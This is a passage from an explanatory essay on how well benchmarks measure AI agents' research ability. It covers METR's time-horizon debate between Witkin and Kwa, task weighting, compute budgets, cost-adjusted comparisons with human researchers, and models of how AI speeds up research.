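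Time shares also go out of date quickly. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and examined records of their use of Claude Code. Over six months, the share of use for designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, and the share for building new features rose from 14% to 37%. Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their AI-assisted work without AI. In a separate study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that the share spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months. Agents are also doing far more work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its coding agent in the research department was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025.

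AI may first change how long researchers spend on their most time-consuming tasks. A survey by the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) found that researchers use AI more for the tasks they spend the most time on. If AI speeds up those tasks, a test that gives them the most weight will become less representative as AI improves, even if it matched researchers' work perfectly at first.

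Human hours also account for less and less of the work. By mid-August 2026, according to Jungco, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A survey of how those researchers spend their time could find a lot of reviewing and very little coding, even while the company produced more code than ever. Coding should then have a small weight if the question is what still keeps people busy, but not if the question is how much of the whole research process AI can do.

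Companies are in the best position to keep such figures up to date, but their surveys need care. The first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asks for the respondent's name, and employees may be reluctant to tell their employer that its product doesn't help them much. It also asks people to recall how much of their work involved AI twelve months earlier, with answers in steps of 20 percentage points.

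Builders can't keep a test's weights permanently correct, but they can publish them with a date and a description of the people they are based on. If they also report a separate score for each activity, a university group and an AI company can each recalculate the total with their own weights, and update it a year later, without rerunning any tasks.

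## Whether the scores run too high or too low: the dispute

Even people who agree on what a test covers disagree about whether its scores make AI look too good or too bad. They are often arguing about different things, because people use research benchmarks to support four separate claims:

- **Level:** how often agents succeed at research tasks today.
- **Growth:** how fast that success rate is rising.
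- **Ability relative to humans:** whether agents do better or worse than researchers.
- **Effect on pace:** how much AI speeds up research as a whole.

In this invented example, one set of tidy tasks mismeasures all four. Last year's model succeeds at 40% of the tidy tasks and 15% of real ones, the new model at 60% and 45%, and human experts at 70% and 50%.

| Claim | On the test | In real research | Error of the test |
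|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 60% | 45% | Too high |
| Growth in a year | 20 points | 30 points | Too low |
| Relative to humans | 10 points behind | 5 points behind | Too low |
| Effect on pace | Up to 2.5 times | At most 1.1 times | Too high |

The tidy files help everyone, but they help the new model least because it handles messy files best. The test therefore overstates the model's ability but understates how much it has improved over earlier models and how well it compares with humans. The estimated 2.5-fold speedup would be right if AI could take over 60% of all research, but the tested activities cause only a tenth of the delays in real projects, which limits the speedup to 1.1-fold.

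### The case against METR's graph

Nathan Witkin makes a detailed case in Transformer that METR's time horizons are too high. In the first time-horizon study, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

Witkin also distrusts the human completion times that define the horizons. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly from people its staff knew professionally. It paid them by the hour, and only the fastest person on each task earned the speed bonus. Maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders on METR's internal issues, which Witkin takes as confirmation that the horizons are too long.

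The usual reply is that such errors raise every model's horizon without changing the trend. METR found similar rates of improvement on messy and clean tasks, which supports this. Witkin answers that the errors probably grow with task length. An expert can't do a ten-second task much faster than a newcomer, but might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour. The true range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and horizons would have grown more slowly than METR estimates.

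Thomas Kwa, one of the study's main authors, defends the trend in a post for METR (2026). The tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so Kwa expects even errors that increase with length to have little effect on the doubling time. If METR's times were right for the shortest tasks but ten times too long for the longest, the true range would be 1,000. That is three tenfold steps instead of four, so each doubling would take a third longer, about nine months instead of seven. The kind of error Witkin describes could therefore make the trend noticeably slower, but only a far larger error would flatten it.

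Errors in task times matter more over shorter stretches of the trend. An increase from one hour to ten contains only 3.3 doublings, and one of them disappears if the times near ten hours are twice as inflated as those near one hour. Kwa concedes that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. However, METR also ignored people who tried a task and failed, and counting them would have increased the task times and therefore the horizons.

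Computer use shows that a very low level of performance doesn't have to mean slow growth. Kwa reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when models have to operate software by looking at a screen. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, Kwa's co-author on the study, recalls that the doubling time there was still similar. The task lengths behind this comparison were rougher estimates, though, and operating software this way isn't research.

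### Tasks that a program can check

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that agents' recent successes are limited to narrow tasks with results that are easy to verify. They expect quick progress on such tasks, for example in making AI systems more efficient, but don't think it will lead to explosive progress in general.

Kwa gives a reason to believe part of this. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, so a gradable test will overstate real-world performance unless it is more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which Kwa considers hard to achieve. This applies even if no answers have leaked, because a contamination-proof task can be completely new and still be the kind of task that models have been trained on most.

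Rein accepts that developers' focus on software can make models look more capable than they are at other kinds of work. But if the training methods are general, companies may be able to apply them to that work with ordinary commercial effort. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this possibility, since they plan to measure how quickly better training and software overcome the weaknesses they found. Their evidence is therefore mainly about the models' level of ability in mid-2026, and much less about its growth.

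Two members of Epoch AI disagree about how much tests are to blame for such gaps. Greg Burnham thinks a high score reliably shows that a model can do tasks like those in the test, and that readers are wrong to expect more. Tom Adamczewski thinks models repeatedly do well on tests meant to represent something broader, but prove less useful than expected. In 2020, he would have predicted much larger economic effects from models that could answer half the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Burnham replies that the effects have been large, including enormous investment in AI. For research tasks, Burnham's advice is safe but gives forecasters little help, because they need to know about work that isn't in the test.

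### The case that agents get too little

Some of the people who build these tests think that scores are often too low. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), METR staff argue that agents could do better on several machine learning benchmarks with more time and money:

- On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours on one GPU to improve a language model, but several stop after two to four. Longer runs tend to score higher.
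- On PaperBench, agents reproduce published papers. Doctoral-level researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but had four times as long.
- On WeirdML, a person would probably need a few hours per task, which would cost hundreds of dollars. Agents spend a few dollars at most.

The argument is convincing for WeirdML and PaperBench, although the post predicts higher scores there without measuring them. PostTrainBench is a weaker example because the agents stopped on their own with hours left. Software that tells them to continue might fix this, but a research team using the same agents would have the same problem. The agents in the shadow evaluations also left much of their budget unused.

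*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with budgets from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At the larger budget, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A small budget can therefore make both the level of capability and its growth look too low.

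It is unclear how much of this applies to research. AISI found the largest gains where agents can check their own work, as in coding, and suggested that gains may be weaker where feedback is delayed or noisy. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Gains may also be weaker for a research agent that has to wait days for an ambiguous training result.

Another argument is that METR's scale gives a model no credit for knowing several fields at once. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes someone who already has the relevant expertise. Multiplying two-digit numbers and solving a simple differential equation may therefore count as equally hard, because each may take such a person a couple of minutes. Rein says METR wanted to factor out expertise because models can answer very difficult science questions but still fail at fairly simple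 jobs with many steps. A project that combines statistics, biology and GPU programming might need three specialists but only one model. However, a large company already employs all three, so it would gain less from this breadth than a lone graduate student would.

Agents in these tests also work without colleagues, and the two sides disagree about how this affects scores. An agent that could ask a colleague might avoid a week of useless work, so solo tests may understate its ability. Witkin quotes METR's view that working or competing with others would probably make tasks harder, which suggests that solo tests overstate ability. Kwa notes that METR has no tasks with repeated human interaction, so its data can't settle the question.

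The evidence that literature bans hold agents back is limited. Web search improved results on MLS-Bench only modestly, and Fable 5 couldn't match a published method even when it had the paper. As for weak software, a reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's article objects that budgeting time and deciding when work is good enough depend on the program around the model. That is plausible, but another model running in different software made similar mistakes on the same question.

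### A forecast that was too low

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the best model's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's median guess was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

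The revision was reasonable. In ten more months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 32 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 82 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, the pace METR estimated in November. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a 5.3-hour horizon would reach only 14 hours at the slower pace. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time.

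Cotra underestimated growth on the test, but that doesn't show that the test understates research ability, because the forecast and the result are both scores on the same kind of test. If METR's tasks made agents look ten times as capable as they are in real research, they would inflate the 24-hour forecast and the 100-hour result equally. The forecast would still have been too low, even though the test overstated research ability.

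Some of Cotra's other evidence bears on that distance. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and Cotra thinks this was better than their measured horizons implied. But these jobs had extremely precise specifications, more precise than those of METR's tasks. They suggest that METR's horizons understate what agents can do with very tidy work, whereas research is usually less tidy than METR's tasks.

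Forecasts could test a benchmark if people used its scores to predict something outside it, such as how many unpublished research questions an agent will answer to experts' satisfaction. Adamczewski's surprise about GPQA is closer to such a test because it compares a score with what happened in the world, but it is a recollection that nobody can check against a written forecast.

### Better than humans at which price

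Giving agents more money raises their scores, but it can worsen their performance relative to humans with the same budget. METR (2026) measured this with the NanoGPT speedrun, defining an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget a human would need to achieve the same improvement. METR estimated, partly from interviews with two prolific competitors, that people need about $2,500 of labor to make training 1% faster.

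METR started its agents from a record set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record, but people would have been better value at any budget above a few thousand dollars.

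METR admits its setup was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, but it doubts cheaper experiments would have raised the largest improvement the agents found. The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The omission matters a lot because Fable 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 on another branch of the speedrun.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach them all. If an agent can reach a share λ of the possible improvements, and agents and humans find improvements at rates a and h, the shares each finds alone with budget x are:

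Agent = λ(1 − e⁻ᵃˣ)

Human = 1 − e⁻ʰˣ

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and works ten times as fast per dollar (a = 1 and h = 0.1, with x in thousands of dollars).

| Budget | Found by agent | Found by human |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $20,000 | 40% | 86% |

An agent would get more than twice the human's results in a test with a $1,000 budget, but less than half in one with a $20,000 budget. Comparing costs doesn't remove the problem, because the agent finds a quarter of the improvements for about a third of what a human would cost but can't find half of them at any price. METR (2026) notes in a review of such measures that the cost ratio is the same at every score only if the two curves differ by a constant factor in cost.

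The model also suggests that newly invented tasks favor agents, because no agent has worked on them before and all the easy improvements remain. In a company's real training code, earlier agents may have found most of these improvements. If so, a contamination-proof task would make agents look better relative to humans than they are in the company's current work, even with identical budgets and rules.

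### From ability to the pace of research

In Cunningham and Shetty's model, a new agent quickly finds the improvements within its reach, and progress then returns to the human rate until a stronger agent arrives. A high score may therefore predict a single jump in progress rather than a lasting acceleration. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to be smoother, since companies release new models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. Their model leaves out the help that AI gives to people, which could raise the human rate.

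In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) writes that how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. A benchmark can help estimate AI's productivity at the activities it covers. Kwa adds that converting time horizons into a research speed-up requires data on how long people spend instructing AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

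Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts of research suited to AI would bring only a small overall gain. If those parts made up 95% of the work, however, the same speed-up would make research as a whole about 17 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is good evidence against the view that there will be no acceleration, but it is compatible with Kapoor and Narayanan's view, since they expect fast progress wherever results are easy to verify.

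New evidence may not bring the two sides together. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, where both camps could explain away results that seemed to contradict them. People who expected slow progress could dismiss a growing list of automated tasks as unusually easy to specify and grade, while people who expected fast progress could dismiss a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a problem with its tools. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. If so, people could remain essential to research even as agents master every task on today's tests.
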